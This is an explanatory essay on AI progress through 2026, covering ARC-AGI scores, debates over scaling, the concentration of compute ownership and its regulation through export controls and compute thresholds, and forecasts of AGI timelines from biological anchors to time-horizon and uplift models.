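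Pretraining alone made little difference to ARC-AGI scores. Chollet reported that GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. That December, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% using a very large amount of inference compute. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026) puts the cost of the o3 preview at roughly $2,000 per task and reports that Mike Knoop, who co-founded ARC Prize with Chollet, credits AI reasoning for the breakthrough. These results are strong evidence against the claim that a larger pretraining run is enough, at least at the scale developers had reached by 2024.

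ARC-AGI-2 used harder puzzles. In December 2025 the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%, according to ARC Prize. The top entry in that year's open competition scored 24%, but cost $0.20 per task, compared with $2.20 for Opus. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) identified the year's main advance as the "refinement loop", in which a system repeatedly revises its solution to a single puzzle.

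ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with turn-based games that have no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. People could solve every game, while AI systems scored less than 1%. The table shows selected scores from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July 9 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
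| Claude Opus 5 | July 24 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 | September 2 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 13 | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.46% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November 5 | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 9 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| GPT-6.2 | November 17 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |

The July scores supported Chollet's warning about familiar tasks, since GPT-5.6 had nearly mastered the puzzles but made little progress in the games. Less than two months later, GPT-6 had a nearly perfect score on the games.

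That score depended partly on the software that connected the model to the games. In the standard setup, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and scored 62.7%. It reached 99.9% when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and compressed long histories. Even the lower score was eight times GPT-5.6's.

Astra used fewer moves than the typical successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to need more moves than people even when it solved a game. The results are good evidence that Astra can learn something new efficiently once trained. But its training took far more data than a person sees in a lifetime, and Chollet's definition is about how much experience a system needs in total.

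The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most work. ARC Prize said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it is hard to accuse the foundation of changing its standard after Astra's success.

### Sutskever's return to research

Ilya Sutskever's doubts about scaling drew attention because he had done so much to promote it at OpenAI. In Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said that AI was returning to research. He did not believe another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

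Sutskever's main complaint was that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and masters every known technique, but will probably have a worse career than a student who does well after 100 hours. He suspected that laboratories were making the problem worse by designing reinforcement learning tasks to resemble the benchmarks they wanted to score well on.

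Sutskever also thought that people have a better value function than AI models, meaning a better sense of how well a task is going before it is finished. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, partly because they notice their mistakes without a teacher. Evolution might explain why people learn to see and move so easily. But he argued that it can't explain how they learn mathematics or programming, which are too recent, so people must have a better general way of learning.

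Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, would benefit if ideas mattered more than compute, since it had raised $3 billion, much less than its largest rivals. Two days after an article about the interview, he clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025).

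The clarification fits the evidence from 2026 better than the idea that scaling had ended, because OpenAI's pretraining improved faster than before and new models made large gains. Nobody has tested his prediction about a hundredfold increase, since GPT-6 Astra used only about twice as much training compute as the largest known run of 2025.

### What the results of 2026 bear on

AI proved major open theorems in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model helped solve long-standing problems in mathematics and scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level questions. A sceptic's essay from the years after GPT-3, *larger language models may disappoint you*, was badly wrong, at least about mathematics, when it predicted that larger models would stay weak at abstract reasoning and that "little will come of it".

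OpenAI credits these successes to years of research and large investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, so they don't show that a larger pretraining run is enough. The newsletter Latent Space also calls Astra "lightly looped", which usually means that a model passes its data through some of the same layers more than once. If that is true of Astra, OpenAI changed the architecture as well.

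Epoch AI tested six models on work that is harder to grade than mathematics, and so less suited to reinforcement learning. The 11 tasks came from its own staff's work and ranged from designing graphics to drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six newer models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

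The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which fits Sutskever's claim that they lack a reliable sense of how well they are doing. But the tasks were few and came from one organisation, whose employees set the standard. If Epoch AI kept the tasks and grading the same, Fable's average also rose by 17 points in less than a month, so closing the gap may not require a new theory of learning.

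People still disagree about whether to call these systems AGI. When Astra came out, Latent Space reported that OpenAI's president had said AGI had arrived. Mollick defined AGI as an AI as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and judged Fable 5.2 "almost" there. Epoch AI's results support the "almost", but they can't show whether more compute or new ideas will close the gap, because both sides expect today's models to fall short somewhere.

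The answer also depends on which methods count as known. More compute would probably not have been enough with the methods of 2020, because reasoning training brought gains on ARC-AGI-1 that larger pretraining runs had not. Someone can still argue that the methods of 2026 need only more compute. To test that, a laboratory would have to keep its methods fixed, train a model with much more compute and see whether it could do Epoch AI's tasks as well as the staff do.

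## How the cost of compute concentrated AI development

A developer pays for a training run once, however many people use the model. GPT-4 cost roughly $150 million to develop, which comes to $150 each for a million customers or $1.50 each for a hundred million. The development cost per customer falls with size for most software, but a few programmers with laptops can still start a software company. A company that wants to train a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, needs thousands of chips before it has any customers.

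Developers with enough money could not always get AI chips. In 2023 some reportedly waited months for cloud servers that had them, while OpenAI had had a large cluster to itself since 2020.

Revenue from a successful model also helps pay for the next one. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's revenue that quarter was $17 billion, enough to cover the spending, whereas a newcomer would have to raise the money from investors.

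This advantage has not shut out every new company. Anthropic was founded after GPT-3 was released, and xAI was founded in 2023. But both reached the frontier by raising billions of dollars, which very few new companies can do.

### Suppliers that are also investors and rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use from cloud companies. The three largest cloud companies, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also invest in AI developers and build their own AI models.

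The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, ordered the five companies in the three biggest partnerships to hand over internal documents. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) lists the publicly reported sums.

| Partnership | Invested | Cloud spending promised in return |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
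| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Much of the money that cloud companies invest in AI developers comes back to them as cloud sales, which FTC staff call "circular spending". The arrangement also limits the investor's risk. One cloud company wrote in an internal document that it could rent the machines to others or use them itself if its partner ran out of money.

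Besides sales, some of the agreements gave the cloud companies a share of the developer's revenue and access to its models and training methods. One cloud company described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model could compete. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said publicly that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft would have "all of the rights to continue the innovation". At least one agreement stopped the developer from releasing a new model through its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud.

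In return, the developers got computing at a discount, sometimes much larger than the discounts the cloud companies advertised. FTC staff couldn't tell whether other big customers got similar terms in private. The staff worried that a cloud company might keep scarce chips from its partner's rivals, that developers would find it hard to change suppliers, and that the cloud companies could use what they learned to compete with their own partners.

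The staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) disagreed with part of the report three days before he became the FTC's chairman. Britain's competition authority examined the same three partnerships and had decided by March 2025 that none met its tests for a merger investigation.

Changing suppliers has since become less of a worry. OpenAI signed cloud deals with Google in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026. Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from xAI, a direct competitor, for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A developer with enough money can now make several suppliers compete for its business, but it still depends on companies that would like to replace it.

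Nvidia has a reason to want more buyers, because the largest cloud and internet companies are designing chips to replace its own. Tunguz (2026), in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, divides Nvidia's $107.6 billion of data-centre sales in one recent quarter into $60.1 billion from these companies and $47.5 billion from smaller clouds and AI laboratories. The smaller buyers are not designing replacements, but they often need Nvidia's help with financing, and Tunguz, a venture capitalist, reports that Nvidia has tightened its terms.

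### Who owns the computing power

In Pilz and colleagues' dataset of AI supercomputers, companies owned about 40% of the computing power in 2019 and 80% in 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%. The United States had about 75% of the total in March 2025 and China about 15%. Britain, Germany and Japan, once prominent in scientific supercomputing, had very little.

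These shares are imprecise because the dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity. The shift towards companies is probably real, since companies publish less about their machines than governments do, so the gaps should make industry's share look too small. The trend in China's share is less certain. It rose to about 40% in the data in early 2022 and then fell, but Pilz and colleagues don't know whether this reflects a real change or only which machines they found.

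Estimates based on chip sales include machines that haven't been publicly disclosed. Using this method, Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter of the world total.

These companies use much of their computing power to recommend posts, choose advertisements and serve cloud customers. The five best-equipped AI laboratories probably used less than half of the world total, but that could change quickly. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two laboratories start with 20% between them, and their computing power grows a third faster than the world's each year. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five.

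The locations of the largest AI data centers are even more concentrated than their ownership. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that only three of the 60 or so largest sites, including some still under construction, are in China. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the leading AI chips.

China compares better with the United States in number of models than in number of machines. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025 and 30 from China. The list is curated, and a notable model need not be a frontier model. OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company Alibaba made 42 of the 95 models on the list.

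### How universities fell behind

The growing need for compute affected universities before GPT-3. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) studied 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. They treated AlexNet's success in 2012 as the start of an unexpected need for GPUs in AI research, and used conferences in other areas of computer science to estimate what would have happened without that need.

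| Group | Papers per AI conference per year, compared with the estimate |
|---|---|
| Large technology companies | 44 more |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | 40 more |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | 14 fewer |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | 5 fewer |

Ahmed and Wahed named the gap the "compute divide". Their comparison is good evidence that AI research became more concentrated than the rest of computer science, but weaker evidence that compute was the cause. Large companies also had better data and paid far higher salaries, and they hired 180 professors away from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. An analysis of the papers' wording showed that companies published more on deep learning, which is consistent with compute being the cause but doesn't rule out these other factors.

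The gap between companies and universities is wider in model building. Companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. Neil Thompson, who helped collect those figures, told MIT Sloan that academics were being "priced out". In 2025, companies made 87 of the notable models on Stanford's list and universities made one.

At $2 per chip per hour, a university would spend about $2.9 million to rent 2,000 chips for a month, enough for only a modest training run. Academics therefore mostly study smaller models or whatever models companies let them use, which makes it harder for outsiders to check the companies' work. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without the training code, so nobody else can repeat the work.

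### What pulls the other way

Matching an old model gets cheaper every year. An H100 running at 40% utilisation does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so repeating GPT-3's training would take

3.15 × 10²³ / (4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 790 million chip-seconds, or 219,000 chip-hours.

At $2 per GPU-hour, training GPT-3 would now cost about $440,000, compared with $5.3 million in 2020. A better balance of parameters and training text would reduce the cost to about $260,000, which a university department could raise. But GPT-6 Astra took about 3,000 times as much training compute as GPT-3, so training a frontier model has become more expensive even though reaching any given level of capability now costs less.

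Open-weight models, which anyone may download, spare most users the cost of training. In 2024, Epoch AI found that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the test. In October 2025, using an index that combines many tests, it estimated an average lag of about three months. Because the two estimates used different methods, the gap may not have shrunk by that much. A gap of some months remained in late 2026.

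Open-weight models lag the frontier by a few months, so no laboratory can charge much for abilities that were new a year ago. This short lag does less to spread control over what is developed next, because most open-weight models near the frontier come from well-funded companies, which can stop publishing them at any time. Users who download one also still need chips to run it.

Governments have tried to help researchers by building computers for them. In the United States, a federal task force asked for $2.6 billion over six years for a National AI Research Resource, and a much smaller pilot began in January 2024. Europe and Britain have opened new supercomputers.

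| Machine | Country | H100 equivalents | Compared with Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | United Kingdom | 5,400 | 0.4% |
| Frontier | United States | 14,600 | 1.0% |
| JUPITER | Germany | 24,000 | 1.6% |
| Colossus 2 | United States (SpaceX) | 1,475,000 | 100% |

JUPITER could in principle repeat GPT-3's training in about nine hours, but a run the size of Astra's would take it more than three years, and its many users would have to stop work during that time. Public machines of this size are useful for testing models and studying how they learn, but they can't give a country its own frontier developer. The two most expensive government systems in Pilz and colleagues' data cost $600 million each, less than a tenth of what xAI's Colossus cost in early 2025.

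### Export controls

Concentration gave governments a way to regulate AI development through chips. Only a handful of companies make them, and officials can count them because they are physical objects, whereas anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm.

In October 2022 the United States banned sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on both processing speed and the speed of their connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, the chip DeepSeek used, whose slower connections kept it within the rules. A year later the US government banned chips that exceeded a processing limit regardless of their connection speed, which included the H800. Nvidia then designed the slower H20.

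American policy has since changed direction several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced limits on chip exports to most of the world, and the Trump administration abandoned them that May. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, a much better chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds.

The controls, which cover advanced chips and the equipment for making them, have clearly held back China's supply. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, the figure could be around 1% by 2028. Some banned chips still reach China. Trade records are consistent with smugglers having moved more than $3 billion worth through Malaysia, or about 86,000 chips at Colossus's cost per chip.

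The effect of the chip shortage on Chinese models is harder to see, since the best of them trail American models by months rather than years. Chinese developers may make better use of fewer chips. Another explanation is that they learn from published research and from the answers of American models, in which case they can follow closely but would struggle to lead. A shortage of chips also limits how many people a company can serve, however good its model is.

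### Compute thresholds

Governments also use training compute to decide which models need extra rules. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but two newer laws also use compute thresholds.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers of these models must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks if their annual revenue is above $500 million.

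GPT-3 was trained with 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, far below both thresholds. GPT-4's training compute exceeds the European threshold, and that of Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra exceeds both.

Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, argued in 2024 that such thresholds are a poor guide to risk because the relationship between compute and ability keeps changing. Earlier estimates of algorithmic progress support her argument. If the compute needed for a given result halves every 8.4 months, a developer can match a 10²⁵-FLOP model with 10²⁴ FLOP about 28 months later. DeepSeek-V3, for example, rivaled GPT-4o with a third of the training compute that the European threshold allows.

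Thresholds based on training compute also don't account for compute used at inference. OpenAI's o1 did much better on a mathematics exam when it could choose among 1,000 attempts at each problem, even though its training compute stayed the same.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler replied in a paper of the same year that a threshold should only be a first filter. A developer knows roughly how much compute a run will take before it starts, but nobody can test the model until it has been trained. The filter also excludes almost all small companies. And when methods improve, developers at the frontier use them too, so the most capable new models still tend to be the ones trained with the most compute.

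The European Commission can add models below the threshold to the list or change the threshold itself, and California must review its definitions every year from 2027. Besides the pretraining run, Europe's count includes compute used for fine-tuning and for generating training data, and California's includes reinforcement learning. Neither law counts the compute a model uses to answer its users.

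Heim and Koessler's reply works well for the newest models but not for older abilities that now take less compute to train. If a model trained in 2026 with 10²⁶ FLOP can help someone build a weapon, a model trained in 2029 with a tenth of that might do the same and fall outside California's law. Regulators would have to test for the ability itself or control access to chips, which restricts both training and inference.

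More models also exceed a fixed compute threshold as training runs grow. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted over 30 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. That threshold once distinguished GPT-4 from other models, but many models well behind the frontier now exceed it.

### Whether having few developers is safer

People who prefer a small number of developers say that governments can watch five companies much more easily than five hundred. A slowdown would also need agreement from fewer companies. In a related argument from 2013, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman mathematically modeled a race to build powerful AI. In their model, each team could go faster by taking fewer precautions, and adding teams could raise the risk of disaster. People who favor fewer developers are particularly worried about open-weight models, because a developer can't recall a model once people have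 downloaded it, and users can train away its safeguards.

Others think concentration is itself the danger. A company that controls the best AI could gain power over its customers, its competitors and perhaps its government, and its mistakes would affect everyone who relied on it. In October 2023 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published a statement calling it naive or dangerous to think that only tight corporate control of AI could keep people safe. Yann LeCun was among the signers. Pilz and colleagues add that companies say less about their research than universities do, so governments may lose track of what the best models can do.

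The two sides often worry about different harms. Keeping models in few hands makes it harder for a criminal to misuse one, but easier for a company or a government to dominate everyone else. A policy can reduce both dangers somewhat, for example by leaving frontier training to a few companies and giving outside researchers a legal right to test their models.

The high cost of compute has kept the number of frontier developers low since GPT-3, but they have raced anyway, which suggests that a small group is not cautious by default. Anthropic, and reportedly OpenAI before it, treated caution as a reason to get ahead, and ChatGPT made Google hurry too. An agreement to slow down is easier to reach and check with few developers, but it still requires negotiation.

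## Forecasting AI progress from training compute

Training compute is easier to predict than many of the other things that might determine when AI reaches a given ability, such as new research ideas. It has grown about fivefold a year for language models since 2020, companies announce large data centres years ahead, and scaling laws relate compute to loss. A forecaster who also knew how much compute an ability requires could work out when a developer would be able to afford it.

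### Effective compute

The usual calculation has four steps:

1. Project how much the biggest spender will pay for one training run.
2. Multiply that by the number of operations a dollar buys. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* calls the result "physical FLOP".
3. Multiply again by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. This gives effective compute, the amount of compute that the base year's methods would have needed for the same performance.
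4. Assume how much effective compute the ability requires, and find the year when developers reach it.

Suppose the forecast starts from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Spending grows 2.4-fold a year and each dollar buys 1.7 times as much computation as the year before, roughly the rates measured up to 2023. Methods become three times as efficient each year, at the low end of the three estimates collected in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Effective compute then grows by a factor of

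2.4 × 1.7 × 3 ≈ 12 a year.

An ability that would have taken 10³⁰ FLOP with 2020 methods is 3.3 million times beyond GPT-3, so developers reach it in

log(3.3 million) / log(12.2) ≈ 6 years.

The table repeats the calculation for harder abilities and for slower progress in methods.

| Compute needed with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Years after 2020, if efficiency triples each year | Years after 2020, if it grows 1.3-fold |
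|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| 10³³ | 8.8 | 13.1 |
| 10³⁶ | 11.5 | 17.3 |

If training compute keeps growing at the faster rate, a thousandfold error in the estimated compute requirement shifts the forecast by less than three years. If developers run out of money or power partway, the same error could shift it by decades.

### Could laboratories have scaled up at once?

"Are we in an AI overhang?", a LessWrong post from July 2020, estimated that GPT-3 cost $5 million in compute and perhaps $10 million in labour. An overhang is a period when people could already build a much more powerful system but haven't realised it. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on capital projects, so any of them could afford $1 billion for a model a hundred times larger. The post raised the concern that such projects were only months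 away.

The forecast was right about the money but too early about when training compute would increase a hundredfold. GPT-4, released in 2023, used about 64 times as much training compute as GPT-3, and Llama 3.1, released in 2024, used 127 times as much. The hundredfold increase therefore took three to four years.

### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, produced the most influential forecast of this kind in the same month. Dario Amodei was one of the technical advisers whose discussions led to it. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Her main formula was

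training compute = *F* × *H* × *n*.

*F* is the computation the model does for each second of experience. Cotra set it at about 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the human brain. *H* is the horizon, the number of seconds the model must act before it gets one useful piece of feedback. *n* is the number of pieces of feedback the model needs, which she estimated from scaling laws and a model size of about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters.

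She was most uncertain about the horizon, the time it takes to get feedback on a task. Predicting a word gives feedback in about a second, but a scientific project might take years to succeed or fail. Her median estimate of the training compute required ranged from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP, depending on the horizon. She added three other comparisons and gave each a probability of being the working approach that needs the least compute.

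| Anchor | FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A human brain's computation over 32 years of life | 10²⁴, before an upward adjustment | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon up to 17 minutes | about 10³¹ | 20% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon up to 12 days | in between | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon up to 32 years | about 10³⁸ | 15% |
| As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | a little above the first network | 10% |
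| All animal brains over the course of evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She assigned the last 10% to the possibility that none of these would be enough. Combined with her projections of spending, chip prices and methods, the weights gave a median of 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

Six years later, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* found that Cotra had been close on spending growth and chip prices, but far too low on algorithmic efficiency. She had assumed efficiency would improve by about 30% a year, and the better estimate was 200%. Over six years, the difference compounds to a factor of 150. She had based her figure mainly on OpenAI's 2020 study of image recognition, then lowered it because she expected a broad goal to be harder to optimise for than a single test. Cotra had said that she spent less time on this input than on any other.

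Later evidence implied that effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra's model and a related one had assumed 3.6-fold. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, which updates the related model, gives about 12-fold for the estimated growth and 2.5-fold for the assumed growth. Correcting the inputs moved the related model's date for AGI from 2043 to 2030.

Even good forecasters underestimated spending on training runs. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar (2023) put the answers of about 30 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, into Cotra's model, which moved its median to about 2090. The superforecasters had expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, whereas Cotra had expected $1 billion by 2025. GPT-4's final run, which finished in August 2022, had already cost about $40 million, counting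 only depreciation and electricity.

Effective compute can also roughly place the largest known run, GPT-6 Astra, on Cotra's scale. The run used 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If methods have become three times as efficient each year since GPT-3, that is equivalent to about 10³⁰ FLOP in 2020 terms, or about 5 × 10³⁰ at four times a year. Both figures are just below her lowest estimate for a brain-sized network. But that estimate assumed about 10¹³ pieces of training data, and under DeepMind's rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the network would need 600 times as many. Her data assumption may therefore have made the forecast too early, although another of her errors made it too late.

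In August 2022, in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra moved her median to 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030. The date she gave in 2020 can't be judged wrong yet, because it was a median and nothing on the scale of the Industrial Revolution has happened. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard, but defended the method as a way to set rough limits on the date. That is a fair use of it, though even as a bound it gave only about an 8% chance that the compute would be affordable by 2030.

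### Clusters and budgets

Forecasts of hardware have been more accurate than forecasts of what it would achieve. In "Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster", part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner extrapolated the growth in training compute from GPT-4's cluster.

| Year | H100 equivalents | Cost | Power | Largest known data centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
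| 2024 | 100,000 | Billions | 0.1 GW | Colossus 1: 100,000 in September |
| 2026 | 1 million | Tens of billions | 1 GW | Colossus 2: 1.475 million in November |
| 2028 | 10 million | Hundreds of billions | 10 GW | – |
| 2030 | 100 million | Over $1 trillion | 100 GW | – |

He called these numbers back-of-the-envelope, but the first two rows have held up very well. He also expected about $500 billion of AI investment in 2026. The four largest builders alone now expect to spend $720–740 billion on capital projects, though not all of it on AI.

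Training runs are further behind than the machines. A hundredfold increase over GPT-4's training compute would be 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and Astra used about half that. Machines capable of a run that size exist, but no publicly known run has used the full capacity of one of the largest.

The 2030 projection is much more doubtful. The cluster would use more than a fifth of current American electricity production, and Aschenbrenner himself thought AGI would probably need a cluster costing $100 billion or less.

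Dario Amodei made a similar forecast about training costs in a 2024 interview. He said that models then cost about $100 million to train and that some in progress cost closer to $1 billion. He expected costs to reach $10 billion to $100 billion in 2025, 2026 or perhaps 2027. If methods and chips also kept improving, he thought there was a good chance that models would become better than most people at most things.

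Whether his cost forecast was right depends on whether cost means renting the chips for a training run or buying the whole machine. At an assumed $4 per chip-hour, renting Astra's 100,000 chips for 109 days would cost about $1 billion, a tenth of his lower figure. Buying a machine like Colossus 2 would cost about $52 billion at Colossus 1's price per H100, and probably less with newer chips. The rental comparison is fairer because his starting figure of $100 million was for a training run, and by that measure costs are behind his forecast with a year left.

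Pilz and colleagues were more cautious about 2030. Extending their trends, they projected that the leading machine would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power. The chips would be much faster than an H100, and at their growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, the machine would equal roughly 16 million H100s by the middle of 2030. Colossus 2 is ahead of this schedule, so the leading machine now has to grow only about 1.9-fold a year to meet it. Power is the hardest requirement to meet, since even the campus SpaceX has proposed for Arizona would have at most 6 gigawatts.

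### From compute to capability

The fourth step is the weakest because nobody knows how much compute general intelligence needs, whereas a company can count its chips. Most objections to biological anchors concern this step.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-time writer on AI risk, did not trust the anchors at all. He expected a new approach to make the calculation irrelevant, and thought that if deep learning were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would find a faster method first. Astral Codex Ten concludes that Yudkowsky was right to expect an earlier date, even though no such approach has appeared. That last point is debatable, because training models to reason was at least a partial break with the methods of 2020.

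The blogger nostalgebraist objected that a complicated model could depend on one or two poorly supported numbers. He mainly criticised the assumption that chips would keep improving, which has caused little error so far. He also pointed out that the estimate of algorithmic progress had little evidence behind it, and this estimate turned out to matter more. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, added that Cotra had made her result look more certain than it was by giving such inputs single values instead of ranges.

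The connection between compute and ability can be loose, and a forecast based only on pretraining compute would have been wrong about some later models. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, noted that several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's had not produced any very large jumps in ability. OpenAI's o3, however, was far more capable than GPT-4o with about the same pretraining loss.

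### Measuring the length of tasks

Some forecasters now start from what models can do. METR estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert would take, and calls this the model's time horizon. Time horizons on software tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the best model would reach a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, then lowered the estimate to about 12 in March after fixing an error. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra wrote that a time horizon of over 100 hours now seemed likely, though it might not be possible to measure.

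Time horizons had become difficult to measure. METR had only 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and had timed people on five of them. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 at least once, so the 95% confidence interval for its time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Long tasks are also not always hard. Counting the horses mentioned in *Anna Karenina* might take one person ten hours, but 300 people with a page or so each could do it in a minute.

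The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses such measurements in place of the biological anchors. Its model is still based on effective compute, but it estimates the amount needed for an "automated coder" from trends in AI performance. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) found time horizons unsatisfactory because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would have. They preferred uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

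Daniel Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 in August 2026, with the excess over 1 doubling every five months, and thought an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, so the wait is

5 × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months,

which points to May 2028. Staff surveys at Anthropic supplied much of the evidence, and people may overestimate how much a tool helps them. With everything taken into account, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's January 2029 and Eli Lifland's January 2030. All three assumed that developers would go as fast as they could.

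### AI's effect on the speed of research

Three months later, the group shortened its forecasts sharply. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from this that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. This means that a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the best human team and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

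Several simple extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. When the group kept only the model runs that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median arrival date was February 2027. But even in its most aggressive forecast, the group had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance of happening by November. Such an unlikely result is a good reason to revise the forecast and also to doubt the model behind it.

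The revision relies heavily on one estimate for one company. Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration of its own research in October. The group's forecasting record is also mixed. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. In the same assessment, they expected growth in training compute to slow.

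Ege Erdil, who co-wrote several studies of algorithmic progress, expects a longer wait. In a November 2026 debate hosted by Dwarkesh Patel, he gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself past every human expert before 2029. His median for full automation was 2040, the same year as Cotra's 2022 median for transformative AI. Some evidence from 2026 also supports a slower view. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) cites AI's continuing difficulty running a business. Epoch AI also tested models on its own work, and none met the standard it expects of staff.

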